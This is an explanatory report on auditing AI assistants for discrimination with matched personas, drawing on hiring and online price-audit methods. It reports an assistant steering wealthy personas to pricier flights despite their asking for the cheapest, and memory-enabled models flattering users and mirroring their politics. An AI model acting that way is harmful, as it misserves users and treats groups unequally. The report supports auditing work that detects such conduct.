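# Paired-persona audits for detecting discriminatory personalisation in AI assistants

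## What a paired audit is and how an assistant comes to treat users differently

A paired-persona audit tests a consumer AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, for discrimination. The auditor builds two user profiles, or personas, that differ in only one attribute, such as wealth, race or gender. The auditor then sends the same request many times from each persona and checks whether the answers differ by more than chance would produce.

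Suppose two people ask, in the same words, for the cheapest flight from Denver to Chicago. One has emails about an investment portfolio in a connected inbox, and the other has emails about overdue bills. Both could buy the same flights at the same fares, yet the assistant recommends more expensive tickets to the person with the portfolio. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on a simulated inventory, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy personas and $128 to low-income ones. Neither user can notice the difference, because each sees only one list of flights and it takes a comparison of the two lists to reveal it.

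### The matched pair

Economists faced the same problem when studying hiring. If Black applicants get fewer jobs than white applicants with similar qualifications, employers may be discriminating, or they may have seen something about the applicants that the researcher did not. Surveys cannot separate these explanations because they record less about a worker than an employer sees. Some researchers therefore sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews, one from each group. But two actors differ in many small ways, and they know what the study is looking for. They are also so expensive that studies use few pairs, so a few bad matches can determine the result.

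Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, used résumés instead of human testers. Between July 2001 and May 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually sending four invented résumés for each, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly chose one stronger and one weaker résumé to carry distinctively African-American names, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and gave the other two distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. The researchers took the names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not identify them as African-American names, although both were common among African-Americans.

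Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 résumés with white names for an interview, compared with 6.45% of the 2,435 with African-American names. White names drew about 50% more callbacks, an advantage that Bertrand and Mullainathan equate to roughly eight extra years of work experience.

The four résumés sent to each employer differed, because identical applications would have looked odd. Names were assigned at random, so over thousands of applications, experience, schooling and home address balanced out between the two kinds of name, leaving only the name to explain the gap. An audit of an assistant can match its pairs more closely. The assistant answers each account separately, without seeing the other's request, so the two requests can be identical word for word.

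The experiment shows only that, among these employers, the name on the résumé changed the chance of a callback. *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, offers two possible explanations for the gap in callbacks, prejudice and a belief that race signals lower productivity, but callback data alone cannot distinguish between them. Bertrand and Mullainathan also did not observe job offers or wages. They point out that they varied names and not race itself. Some employers may not have inferred race from the name, and many African-Americans have names that do not indicate their race.

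The gap is also an average, and individual cases vary widely around it. For about 88% of the advertisements, employers treated the two groups of names equally, nearly always because they called nobody. They favoured the white names for 8.4% of advertisements and the African-American names for 3.5%. Someone who looked only at an advertisement from that last group would have concluded that employers discriminate against white applicants.

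In the corresponding audit of an assistant, the *cue* is whatever signals the attribute, such as a name or a remark in an old chat. A *matched pair* is two personas that differ only in that attribute, as far as the assistant can see. The *gap* is the average difference in outcome between the two sides.

### Personalisation, price discrimination and steering

Much of the remaining vocabulary comes from audits of shopping sites. *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (Hannak, Soeller and colleagues, 2014) counted a difference between two users' search results as personalisation only if it came from something attached to the user's request, such as a cookie, the browser or the internet address. Differences that arose because two data centres held different versions of the stock list did not count. The same idea applies to assistants, though the list of possible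 causes is longer. In this report, *personalisation* means any change in output caused by what the system knows or infers about the user.

*Price discrimination* means showing different users different prices for the same item. Amazon once briefly tested prices that varied for frequent shoppers. *Steering* means showing different users different items, or the same items in a different order, without changing any prices. The travel site Orbitz did this when it ranked expensive hotels higher for people on Apple computers. The Chicago flights are also a case of steering, because no fares were changed.

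None of these terms implies wrongdoing. Economists count student discounts and coupons as price discrimination, and users often want personalisation. Hannak and colleagues give the example of a search for "router", which could mean a woodworking tool or network equipment. A shop that remembers past searches can guess which. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), the company's account of its newest memory system, gives many similar examples. A vegetarian gets meal ideas without meat, and an underwater photographer gets a flash trigger that fits the camera housing they mentioned months earlier. An audit that flagged every difference between users would flag all of these cases.

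An audit that finds personalisation must still determine whether it is discriminatory. That depends on which attribute drives the difference and what the user asked for. The vegetarian had told the assistant about a diet, which is relevant to the meal. The person with the portfolio had asked for the cheapest flight, and the portfolio is irrelevant to that request.

### What an assistant has to go on

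A language model produces its answer from the text it is given, which engineers call the context. Besides the user's message, the context includes instructions added by the provider's software and, depending on the product and its settings, notes about the user. Willison (2025), in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, describes how ChatGPT at the time kept a running summary of earlier conversations and inserted it at the start of each new chat. Anything in the context can change the answer. A model trained on human writing has absorbed associations between kinds of people and the things they buy, so it can steer wealthy users to expensive flights even if nobody wrote a rule telling it to.

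The most obvious source of information about a user is the chat itself. Users mention personal attributes outright when they write "I'm a nurse" or "my husband and I". Their language, spelling and dialect also reveal more than they intend.

An assistant can also draw on account data. Willison got ChatGPT to print the profile it was working from, which included the name on the account, the country, the type of phone, the local hour, the age of the account, the subscription plan and the average message length. It also included notes on Willison's manner, such as a "lighthearted or theatrical approach" to creative topics. Willison had deliberately provided hardly any of this information. Two personas on different phones or plans are therefore not a matched pair for an audit, even if their chats are identical.

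The broadest source is memory and whatever the user has connected to it. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing directions from the user), stored files and content from connected apps such as Gmail. Depending on the settings, ChatGPT can also use the account name. According to the same page, it may use remembered details to word its web searches, for example by adding a location or a diet to a search for restaurants. When it does, two users with identical requests start from different search results.

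These details can resurface in unrelated chats. Willison uploaded a photograph of a dog and asked for the dog in a pelican costume. The picture included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where Willison lives, which had come up in earlier chats. This was harmless, and easy to spot because it was written on a sign. If the same kind of detail led an assistant to put a more expensive hotel at the top of a list, nothing in the list would show the user why.

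A user's attributes can be implied without being stated. A quarterly portfolio statement in an inbox implies that the user has money, and a question about a child's school implies that the user is a parent.

### What ChatGPT's memory holds

Several groups have studied what ChatGPT stores, using conversation histories that users downloaded and donated. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, worked with 80 regular users, nearly all from the United States and Europe. Of these, 65 had at least one saved memory, for a total of 2,050. The researchers traced each memory back to the message that prompted it and searched that message for words that signal a request to save, such as "remember", "save" or "note that". ChatGPT had saved 96% of the memories without such a request.

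Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 12,112 memories from 766 users, and found that 99.4% were unprompted. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found more than 95% among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, using a search that covered several languages and allowed for misspellings. These two samples probably overlap, since both draw on a pool of roughly 1,200 donated histories that includes users from India, Brazil and Pakistan. Keyword searches also miss requests that don't use the expected words, but a few missed requests would not change the conclusion that users seldom decide what goes into the memory.

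Garimella estimates that about 65% of memories hold nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. The rest include details that an assistant could use to discriminate. Names appeared in 14.6% of memories; occupations, employers and other economic details in 5.8%; locations in 4.2%; and family circumstances in 3.7%. Dash and colleagues found personal data, as European data-protection law defines it, in 28% of the memories they studied. They found the specially protected kind, which covers health, religion, sexual orientation and political opinion, in 7%, and most of that was health data.

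Those shares of memories are low, but most users had at least one such memory. In the same study, 59 of the 65 users with memories had some personal data stored, and 35 had some of the specially protected kind. For 62% of participants, the memories included an economic detail, which an assistant would need in order to treat users differently by wealth.

All of these content figures are estimates, because language models sorted the memories into categories. Dash and colleagues checked 100 memories by hand and agreed with the model 74% of the time on the legal categories. Garimella calls the larger analysis a first pass.

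The stored notes also do not always match what the user said. When Dash and colleagues had a model compare each memory with the user's history, it rated 77% as stated outright or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and the remaining 9% as having weak support or none. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana, which is a fairly safe guess. Zaman and Hoque describe a more troubling version, in which passing mentions of symptoms become lasting diagnostic traits. An assistant could therefore treat someone differently because of an attribute they do not have.

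These audits describe the list of saved memories, which ChatGPT introduced in April 2024. OpenAI has since moved towards memory that a background process compiles from many conversations and keeps revising, with a major new version in 2026. Users of that system see a summary, which OpenAI says may be incomplete. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) measured how much stored information users cannot see. In June and July 2026 they gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika invented personal details too unusual for a model to guess, then questioned each product to see which details appeared in its answers. On average, the memory visible to users revealed about 20% less than the product had stored. Some of the details still appeared in all five products after deletion. An auditor therefore cannot rely on the settings page to find out what an assistant has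 stored about a persona, and it is hard to clear a used account fully for another test.

### Prices, selections and prose

An audit can look for differences in the prices an assistant quotes, the options it selects or the prose it writes. A single answer about health insurance may contain all three, with a monthly premium, a shortlist of plans and a few paragraphs of advice.

Prices are the easiest to compare because the auditor can subtract one persona's quote for an item from the other's. Selections are a little harder because the two lists may share only some items, or have the same items in a different order. The auditor has to choose a summary, such as the share of items in common or the average price of the recommended items. The flight figures above are averages of this kind.

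Differences between two written answers can't be measured by subtraction, as differences in price can. An assistant might warn one user about a risk but not another, explain a loan patiently to one and curtly to the other, or agree more readily with one of them. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports on research at MIT and Penn State that compared several models with and without memory, using the conversations of 38 people. With memory on, the models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear and to mirror their political views. Such answers could leave a user worse informed even if no price or product changed.

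### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

It then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The temperature, *T*, sets how random the draw is. At lower temperatures, the model picks the most likely token more often. Each token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next one, so one different draw near the start can lead to a completely different answer.

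Suppose an assistant answers a certain request by recommending a cheap flight 60% of the time and an expensive one 40% of the time, whoever is asking. Two identical users will then get different recommendations in 48% of pairs (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Now suppose that signs of wealth raise the chance of the expensive flight from 40% to 50%. A wealthy and a poor user will get different recommendations in 50% of pairs, hardly more than before, although the wealthy user is now a quarter more likely to be recommended the expensive flight. Comparing how often each group is recommended the expensive flight therefore shows the change much more clearly than counting mismatched pairs.

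Live products add further variation. Hannak and colleagues list changing stock, inconsistencies between data centres, and companies' experiments on random subsets of users. An assistant that searches the web while it answers is exposed to all of these, so two screenshots of different answers prove very little. An auditor first has to know how often two identical personas would get different results. The auditors of shopping sites measured this by running one of their personas twice.

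## How online price audits separate personalisation from noise

Hannak and colleagues tested 16 American websites in spring 2014. Ten were general retailers, including Walmart, Home Depot and Best Buy. The other six, including Expedia and Priceline, were travel sites where they searched for hotels and rental cars. They left out Amazon because many separate merchants sell through it, which makes Amazon's own behaviour hard to measure.

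The researchers ran 20 searches on each site. The JCPenney searches included "pillows", "sunglasses" and "chairs". For hotels and rental cars, they searched for a short and a long booking in each of ten cities, from Miami to Cairo.

### One search, three pages

To see what ordinary customers get, the researchers recruited 300 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $1 each. A hundred searched the retailers, a hundred searched for hotels and a hundred for rental cars. The recruits set their browsers to send traffic through the researchers' proxy, a server that relayed each request to the website. A web page then ran all the searches in the recruit's own browser, so the website received any cookies (small files that let a site recognise a returning visitor) it had left there before.

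Each time a customer's search passed through the proxy, it sent two more copies from an automated browser with no cookies. Every search therefore produced three pages, one for the customer and two for identical blank visitors. Any difference between the blank visitors' pages had to be noise. The second blank visitor is the *twin control*, a run configured exactly like another run to measure noise.

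Suppose prices differ for 1% of products between the two blank visitors' pages, and for 4% between the customer's page and a blank visitor's page. Personalisation then accounts for roughly 3 percentage points. The method gives this rate over many searches, but it cannot show that the site personalised the price of a particular product, since any single difference might be part of the 1% that is noise.

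The subtraction works only if noise affects all three searches equally. The proxy therefore sent them at the same moment, so that a hotel selling out would affect every page. It sent them from the same internet address in Boston, so that regional prices could not differ between them. It always contacted the same server for a given website, which ruled out differences between data centres. Because the shared address hid where the recruits lived, this experiment could not have detected pricing by location.

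### Measuring the difference between two pages

Here are two invented pages of hotel results for the same search.

| Position | Blank visitor | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hotel A, $100 | Hotel A, $100 |
| 2 | Hotel B, $150 | Hotel D, $300 |
| 3 | Hotel C, $200 | Hotel C, $200 |
| 4 | Hotel D, $300 | Hotel E, $250 |

The *Jaccard index* measures how much two pages overlap by dividing the number of items on both pages by the number of distinct items across the two. If three hotels appear on both pages and there are five hotels in all, the index is 3/5, or 0.6. The index ranges from 0, for pages with no items in common, to 1, for pages with the same items.

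*Kendall's tau* measures how similar the order of the shared hotels is on the two pages. It is the number of pairs of shared hotels that both pages rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A comes before C and D on both pages, but C and D have swapped, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The same order scores 1 and a complete reversal scores −1.

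Neither measure is affected by price. Swapping two cheap hotels lowers tau as much as moving an expensive one to the top. To detect steering, Hannak and colleagues borrowed a measure from research on search engines called *normalised discounted cumulative gain*, or nDCG. It normally rewards a page for putting the most relevant results first. They replaced relevance with price, so that a page scores higher when expensive items are near the top. With *g*ᵢ as the price of the item in position *i*, the score of a page with *k* items is

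DCG = *g*₁ + Σ *g*ᵢ / log₂ *i*, summed from *i* = 2 to *k*

The auditor then divides this score by that of the most expensive page possible, built from all the items that any of the searches returned. For the hotels, that page would list D, E, C and B, and score 300 + 250 + 200/1.58 + 150/2, or about 751. The blank visitor's page scores 526 and the customer's 651. Dividing by 751 gives 0.70 and 0.87, so the site has steered the customer towards more expensive hotels. Swapping the first two results doesn't change the score, because the logarithm of 2 in base 2 is 1, which gives the top two positions equal weight.

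All three measures can change without any hotel altering its price. To measure price discrimination, the researchers counted how many of the items on both pages had different prices. If the customer's page had listed Hotel C at $215, one of the three shared hotels would have had an inconsistent price, with a difference of $15.

These numbers mean little until the auditor has the same measurements for the twins. On Orbitz, the recruits' hotel pages had an average Jaccard index of 0.85 against a blank visitor's page. The two blank visitors' pages also scored 0.85 against each other, so the recruits' score is not by itself evidence of personalisation.

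### What the recruits' pages revealed

On Sears, Walmart and Priceline, the recruits saw a different selection of items more often than the twins did. On those three sites and Newegg, the order also differed more, with tau at least 0.1 lower than for the twins. The reordering was related to price only on Sears, which put cheaper products nearer the top for the recruits than for the blank visitors.

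On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had inconsistent prices. The rate was higher on Home Depot, Sears and several travel sites, where it was also clearly higher for recruits than for the twins. When prices differed on these sites, the recruits got the higher price on average. One recruit saw a hotel at $633, while both blank visitors saw it at $565.

Hannak and colleagues give two different counts of the sites that personalised results for their recruits. Their abstract gives nine, which their conclusion divides into four general retailers and five travel sites, while their introduction gives eight. A later experiment with scripted accounts identified a cause of the personalisation on seven sites.

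The researchers could not identify the cause of personalisation from the recruits' data alone. Depending on the site, between 2% and 12% of recruits saw inconsistent prices on more than 0.5% of products, and many of these people got personalised results on several sites. They probably had something in common that the sites responded to. But each recruit had a different mix of browser, purchases and accounts, and their cookies were mostly random codes that the researchers could not interpret. The researchers found no link between personalisation and the choice of browser or operating system.

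### Finding the cause with scripted accounts

The researchers then simulated users so that they could change one feature at a time. The features were the browser, the operating system, whether the user was logged in, and the history of clicks and purchases. To test a feature with three possible values, they ran four automated browsers, one for each value and a fourth that duplicated one of the others. Each day the browsers sent the same 20 searches simultaneously from neighbouring internet addresses.

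A purchase history is expensive to fake, so the researchers booked hotel rooms that required no payment until arrival and later cancelled all the bookings. Every night for a week, one account booked the most expensive room for a given search and another booked the cheapest. The rooms averaged $329 and $108 a night. Two more accounts only clicked on the most and least expensive results, and two did nothing and served as controls.

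The tests produced more than 360 graphs, and most showed neither steering nor price discrimination. None of the features had any effect on the rental-car sites, and only one of the ten general retailers showed an effect from any feature.

The clearest price discrimination was at Cheaptickets and Orbitz, two sites run by the same company. Users who logged in got different prices on about 5% of hotels, on average $12 lower, and the sites labelled these as "Members Only" deals. Travelocity also cut prices by about $15 on about 5% of hotels for people browsing on an iPhone or iPad, but gave no sign of the discount.

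On most days, Home Depot showed phone users an almost entirely different and more expensive selection of products than it showed desktop users. Science News reported that the products shown averaged $120 on a desktop and $230 on a smartphone. Android users also saw different prices on about 6% of items, with an average difference of 41 cents. The company may have run separate mobile and desktop sites without intending to charge anyone more. Hannak and colleagues still count these differences as personalisation because the device reliably triggered them.

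On Priceline, accounts that had clicked on or booked cheap rooms saw results in a much different order from other accounts. The new order was unrelated to price, so the researchers could not call it steering.

These causes explain little of what the recruits saw. None of the recruits used a phone or tablet, so the mobile effects cannot account for their results. Member discounts lower prices, but the recruits saw higher prices than the blank visitors did. The recruits also got different prices on rental cars, for which the researchers found no cause using the scripted accounts. Expedia denied discriminating on rental cars. According to the project page at Northeastern University, the researchers rechecked their data and confirmed that real users saw altered prices significantly more often than the controls did.

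Tests with real users can detect personalisation that depends on something the auditor never thought to simulate, while tests with scripted accounts can establish a cause, but only among the features the auditor chose to vary. Hannak and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show that a site does not personalise. The study found differences by device, membership and history, but neither experiment tested whether results differed by race, gender or income, so the findings do not show discrimination against a group.

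### When the twins disagree

On Expedia and Hotels.com, the control and its twin never got matching results. A browser identified as Chrome got the same results as one identified as Firefox, but different results from a second Chrome browser.

The researchers suspected an A/B test, in which a company shows different versions of its site to random groups of users and compares how they behave. To check, they used a browser that cleared its cookies after every search. Expedia treated it as a new visitor each time, and the results it received switched at random between three versions. About 62% of them matched one version, 21% another and 9% the third. Browsers that kept their cookies got the same version for weeks, until Expedia reshuffled the groups. Two of the versions put more expensive hotels near the top, and the other shared less than 40% of its results with them. Expedia later confirmed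 that it tested extensively on its users.

An auditor without a twin account could easily have misread this. Suppose one account posed as a wealthy user and another as a poor one, and Expedia happened to put them in different groups. The wealthy account might have seen more expensive hotels every day for three weeks because of its group rather than its apparent wealth. Repeating the searches would have made the mistake more convincing, because each account stayed in its group. An auditor can avoid this only by running many accounts for each persona, so that each persona is spread over all the groups. An AI company that tests new versions on a random share of its users creates the same problem for an audit of its assistant.

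### Prices that depend on place

Hannak and colleagues held location fixed because other researchers had already studied it. Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues built a browser extension called $heriff (*Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce*, 2013). When a shopper highlighted a product's price, the extension requested the same page from 14 locations around the world and reported the price shown to each. Between January and May 2013, 340 people in 18 countries used it about 1,500 times.

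The checks pointed to 21 retailers with varying prices. The researchers then collected daily prices for up to 100 products from each retailer for a week, and found gaps of 10% to 30% at most of them. They discarded any gap that exchange rates could explain, and checked by hand for taxes and shipping. Finland was the most expensive location overall. One home-improvement retailer charged more in New York than in Chicago.

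Hannak and colleagues object that this work had no duplicated accounts to measure noise. The objection has less force for the location results, because at most of the retailers nearly every request showed a price difference, day after day, and random glitches would not do that. Still, these were differences between places, and the researchers did not connect them to any group of people.

The team also tested whether prices differed between people. Its 2012 study had introduced two personas with invented browsing histories, one affluent and one careful with money. In 2013 the team sent both to the retailers from the same place at the same time, and the prices were identical.

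The team's research inspired the *Wall Street Journal* to run its own test, according to VentureBeat. In December 2012 the newspaper reported that the office-supply chain Staples charged $15.79 or $14.29 for the same stapler, depending on the shopper's estimated location. Reporters checked the stapler's price 20 times from each of more than 42,000 US ZIP codes. Areas that tended to get the discount had higher average incomes than areas that tended to pay full price, according to the excerpts in TheBlaze's *Think You're Getting a Good Deal?* (2012).

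Staples does not seem to have based its prices on income. The newspaper compared the prices with local income, race, population and distance from a Staples store, but the best predictor was distance from a rival's store, which appeared to explain more than 90% of the pattern, according to a passage quoted in mathbabe's *Staples.com rips off poor people; let's take control of our online personas* (2013), a post on a data-science blog. Staples cut its prices where an OfficeMax or Office Depot was within about 20 miles, and poorer areas had fewer of these stores. One reader of the blog argued that this left no evidence of discrimination against the poor. The blogger replied that poor people would still pay more in general, whatever the formula. Both are right about the facts, but the audit cannot settle whether the formula or its effect should determine if the pricing was discriminatory.

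Race became an issue in online price audits with The Princeton Review, which prepares students for the SAT, the American college admission test. Its website asked customers for a ZIP code before quoting a price for online tutoring. In *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service*, Vafa, Haigh and colleagues entered 33,000 ZIP codes and found three different prices, apparently set by region. They had not yet shown who paid more.

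For *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, Larson, Mattu and Angwin of the news organisation ProPublica collected the prices again in July and August 2015 and matched them with census data for each ZIP code. The most expensive package cost between $6,600 and $8,400. Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely as other residents to live where the company charged one of the higher prices. People in high-income areas were about twice as likely as people elsewhere to live where it charged those prices.

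Many Asian Americans live in wealthy areas, but income could not explain the whole pattern. When Larson and colleagues split the ZIP codes at the national median income, the ratio fell to 1.4 in the areas above the median and rose to 2.2 in those below it. Removing New York City, where everyone got the highest price, made little difference.

The Princeton Review attributed its prices to business costs and local competition. In a statement reported by Fortune (2015), it added that the expensive areas would also have more financial workers, journalists and Democratic voters, because those groups cluster in places like New York. This is a plausible explanation of the pattern, but Asian customers as a group were still more likely to get a high price, even though an Asian and a white customer who entered the same ZIP code got the same price.

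In both cases, the number of ZIP codes was limited, so the auditors could test nearly all of them and then look up who lived in each one. Auditors of an AI assistant can't do the same with chat histories, because there are too many possible histories to test and no census data on which kinds of people have which ones.

### Whether the seller notices the persona

Mikians and colleagues found identical prices for their affluent and thrifty personas. The retailers may have charged rich and poor customers the same prices, or they may not have detected that one persona was meant to be affluent.

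Karan, Balepur and Sundaram, in *Your Browsing History May Cost You*, treat separating personalisation from noise as the central difficulty in auditing what they call an opaque market, where each buyer sees only the price offered to them. An audit needs what they call *consensus*, meaning that the auditor and the seller agree on what distinguishes the two buyers. Physical audits of housing can achieve this by sending a Black and a white applicant to the same broker. But a website has only a record of the pages each buyer visited, and tracking companies may draw different conclusions from the same record.

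The researchers built nine profiles by visiting different sets of websites, and described each profile only by those visits. They did not call a profile "wealthy" or "female", because they could not know whether a seller saw it that way. They assumed only that trackers recorded the visits and that sellers could tell the profiles apart.

They then sent the profiles to the travel site Kayak, which gathers offers from many sellers. They ran 112 flight searches a day for 58 days, and 50 hotel searches over 116 days. They compared two prices only when the same seller offered an identical flight or room at the same time. This produced 4.2 million comparisons for flights and 11.1 million for hotels.

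By chance alone, two profiles would see different flight prices 8.3% of the time, with an expected difference of 44 cents. For hotels, the figures were 2.3% and 9 cents. By comparison, some profiles could expect to pay up to $6 more for a flight than the best-treated profile, and up to $3 more for a hotel. Many but not all sellers varied their prices with browsing history. A profile with no history got the best flight prices on average, but several profiles with a history got better hotel prices than it did.

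This is stronger evidence of personalised pricing than the earlier audits had found, but it doesn't show whether prices varied by race, gender or wealth. The researchers gave up the ability to identify which group was treated differently so that they could be sure the difference was real.

### Instacart in 2025

In September 2025 the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the magazine publisher Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union tested Instacart, an American grocery-delivery platform. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests, each at one Safeway or Target store. Volunteers joined a video call, chose the same store, added the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets at the same time, and then sent in screenshots of the prices. For one test, they met in a conference room in Washington, which removed any effect of their location.

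In all, 437 people took part, but many screenshots were incomplete or showed the wrong product or store. The analysis used 193 of them. Of the items tested, 74% had more than one price, and some had five. On those items the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and for some products it was 23% above. A dozen eggs at one Washington Safeway cost from $3.99 to $4.79. Whole baskets varied in price by about 7% on average.

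Groundwork Collaborative estimates that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. That figure would apply only to a family that kept getting the higher prices, but the tests did not follow anyone over time.

The organisers had no twin controls, but the pattern of prices let them largely rule out random error. At a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, about 97% of shoppers fell into seven groups, and everyone within a group saw the same price for every item. Random errors were very unlikely to give so many people identical prices across a whole basket, so Instacart or its partners must have sorted the shoppers somehow.

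The organisers asked the volunteers about their age, race, gender and income, and compared average prices between demographic groups. They also ran regressions that took several characteristics into account at once. The differences were small and not statistically meaningful. This agrees with Instacart's explanation that it assigned shoppers to price tests at random and used no personal data.

The Instacart audit is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it may appear. The 193 volunteers were spread over five stores, and dividing them again by race or income leaves small groups in which a modest price gap could go unnoticed. They were largely Consumer Reports members and were not representative of the population. The organisers asked about past use of Instacart only in the Target tests, so they could not check whether regular customers paid more at Safeway. The audit established that shoppers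 got different prices, but it did not link those prices to any group.

The audit's publication on 9 December 2025 had quick effects. Instacart ended the price tests on 22 December, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. By then, Reuters had reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was investigating Instacart. In January 2026, the New York Attorney General asked Instacart about its compliance with the state's law on disclosing personalised prices.

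Instacart said it would still let shops and brands test discounts and promotions. Personal data is more likely to matter there, since the company had told the organisers that brands advertising on its platform may use shoppers' behaviour to decide on offers. The September tests had already found a discount that looked larger to some shoppers than to others. At a Washington Safeway, everyone could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price beside it ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, a difference that an audit recording only the price charged would have missed.

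### What carries over to an assistant

An auditor of an assistant can still send simultaneous requests from neighbouring internet addresses and run a twin of each persona. The measures of overlap and order also work on any answer that contains a list of products. The difficulty comes from the assumptions that the price audits made about the page they were measuring.

One of those assumptions is weakening even in shops. In CBS News' *Why AI could end the price tag as we know it* (October 2026), Lindsay Owens, chief executive of Groundwork Collaborative, warns that the fixed price tag, a norm since the 1860s, is "at risk of extinction".

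| Assumption | How price audits relied on it | Whether it holds for an assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed item | The same hotel or box of crackers was on both pages, so auditors could subtract one price from the other. | Often fails. The assistant may recommend different products to each persona, or describe a service too vaguely to match. |
| A posted price | The website printed a price beside each item. | Holds when the assistant repeats a merchant's price. Fails when it produces the figure itself, such as an estimate of a fair salary. |
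| A near-deterministic page | On most sites in 2014, fewer than 0.5% of products had inconsistent prices, so a small excess was visible. | Fails. Two identical personas will usually get differently worded answers, and often different recommendations, so the auditor needs many more repetitions. |
| Known client data | Auditors set the cookies, browser and internet address of each scripted account themselves. | Partly fails. The auditor decides what each persona tells the assistant, but cannot see everything it stores or infers. |

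## Deciding which differences count as discrimination

The two sides arguing about Staples agreed on who paid more but disagreed about what makes a price difference wrong, so collecting more prices would not have settled their argument.

An auditor should decide which differences count as discrimination before collecting any data. An assistant's answers can differ in many more ways than prices can, including in their choice of products, length, tone and warnings. Some of these features will differ between two sets of answers by chance, and an auditor who reads the answers first can nearly always find a reason why one of the differences is unfair. The same difference can even seem unfair to either group, depending on what the personas asked for. Gemini recommended more expensive flights to wealthy personas who wanted the cheapest fare, which served the wealthy personas badly. If everyone had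 asked for a comfortable flight, the same averages might have meant that poor personas were being offered worse flights.

One sentence can be enough to define which differences count as discrimination, for example "When users ask for the cheapest fare, the average recommended fare should not rise with signs of wealth, because the users have already said what they want." This specifies the request, the attribute, the outcome, the direction of the difference and the reason it counts.

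### Four standards

Some questions have the same correct answer no matter who asks. Suppose a worker was fired the day after reporting a safety hazard and asks whether the employer broke the law. The answer depends on the facts and the jurisdiction, not on the worker's wealth. If the assistant tends to tell rich workers "yes" and poor workers "no", at least one group is getting bad advice. The auditor can see this without a theory of fairness, but does need to check that the attribute is irrelevant. Age would matter if the worker suspected age discrimination, because the main US federal law on it protects only people aged 40 and over.

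In other cases the user states a goal, such as finding the cheapest fare, and the answer does not meet it. The auditor can then use that goal to work out the best available answer and measure how far each persona's answer falls short. This is not possible when the user asks only for a "good" flight, because the request does not specify what makes one flight better than another.

An assistant can also give one group worse answers, or refuse to help it, even when the two groups need different answers. A meal plan for a diabetic should differ from one for a marathon runner, but both should be safe and complete. To check this, auditors need a measure of quality that applies equally to both plans.

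Finally, a difference can break the law. The auditor then has to name the jurisdiction, the attribute and the kind of transaction. US federal civil-rights law does not generally protect people from discrimination by wealth, so the flight recommendations could defeat the user's goal without breaking that law.

All four standards can apply to a single request. Suppose a user wants to borrow $10,000 for a used car and repay it over four years, and asks for the loan with the lowest total cost. The user adds that the dealer charged them $900 for a warranty they never agreed to, and asks whether they have to pay it. The auditor sends this request from personas with the same income, credit score and town, but with names that suggest they are Black or white.

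The assistant's advice about the warranty should not depend on the persona's name. If it tells one group to refuse the charge and tells the other that the charge is probably binding, it has misinformed one group about the law.

The user has also asked for the cheapest loan. If they could get a loan at either 7% or 9%, the 9% loan would cost about $450 more in interest over the four years. An assistant that recommends the 9% loan more often to one group is failing that group, even if the loan has other advantages.

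Both groups might get the 7% loan and still get answers of different quality. One might receive a comparison of five lenders and a warning that dealers often add a margin to the interest rate. The other might receive one lender's name and a suggestion to see a financial adviser. Neither answer contains an error, but the second group has less information to bargain with.

Under the legal standard, the relevant law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids racial discrimination in lending. Its regulations extend that ban to businesses that regularly refer applicants to lenders, and this might cover an assistant. If the personas differed in wealth instead of race, the other three standards would apply in the same way, but the act would not protect the poorer persona simply for being poor.

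When a man and a woman of 50 each ask which cancer screenings they are due for, the woman's list should include a mammogram, but most men's should not. Identical lists would serve at least one of them badly, so an auditor should check each list for correctness and ignore the difference between them. Some medical adjustments can do harm, however. American laboratories long used a formula that estimated better kidney function for Black patients than for others with the same blood test result, which could delay their placement on the transplant list. In 2021 a task force of kidney specialists recommended dropping race from the formula.

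### Treatment, impact and guesses from averages

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means applying the same rule to everyone when it burdens one group more and lacks a good enough justification. The leading case on disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a company required a high-school diploma for better jobs. In North Carolina at the time, 34% of white men had a diploma, compared with 12% of Black men, and the company could not show that the jobs required one.

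A paired test is well suited to finding disparate treatment. If changing only the name changes the answer, the assistant is treating people differently because of the name. Courts usually also look for a discriminatory motive, a concept that is hard to apply to a language model.

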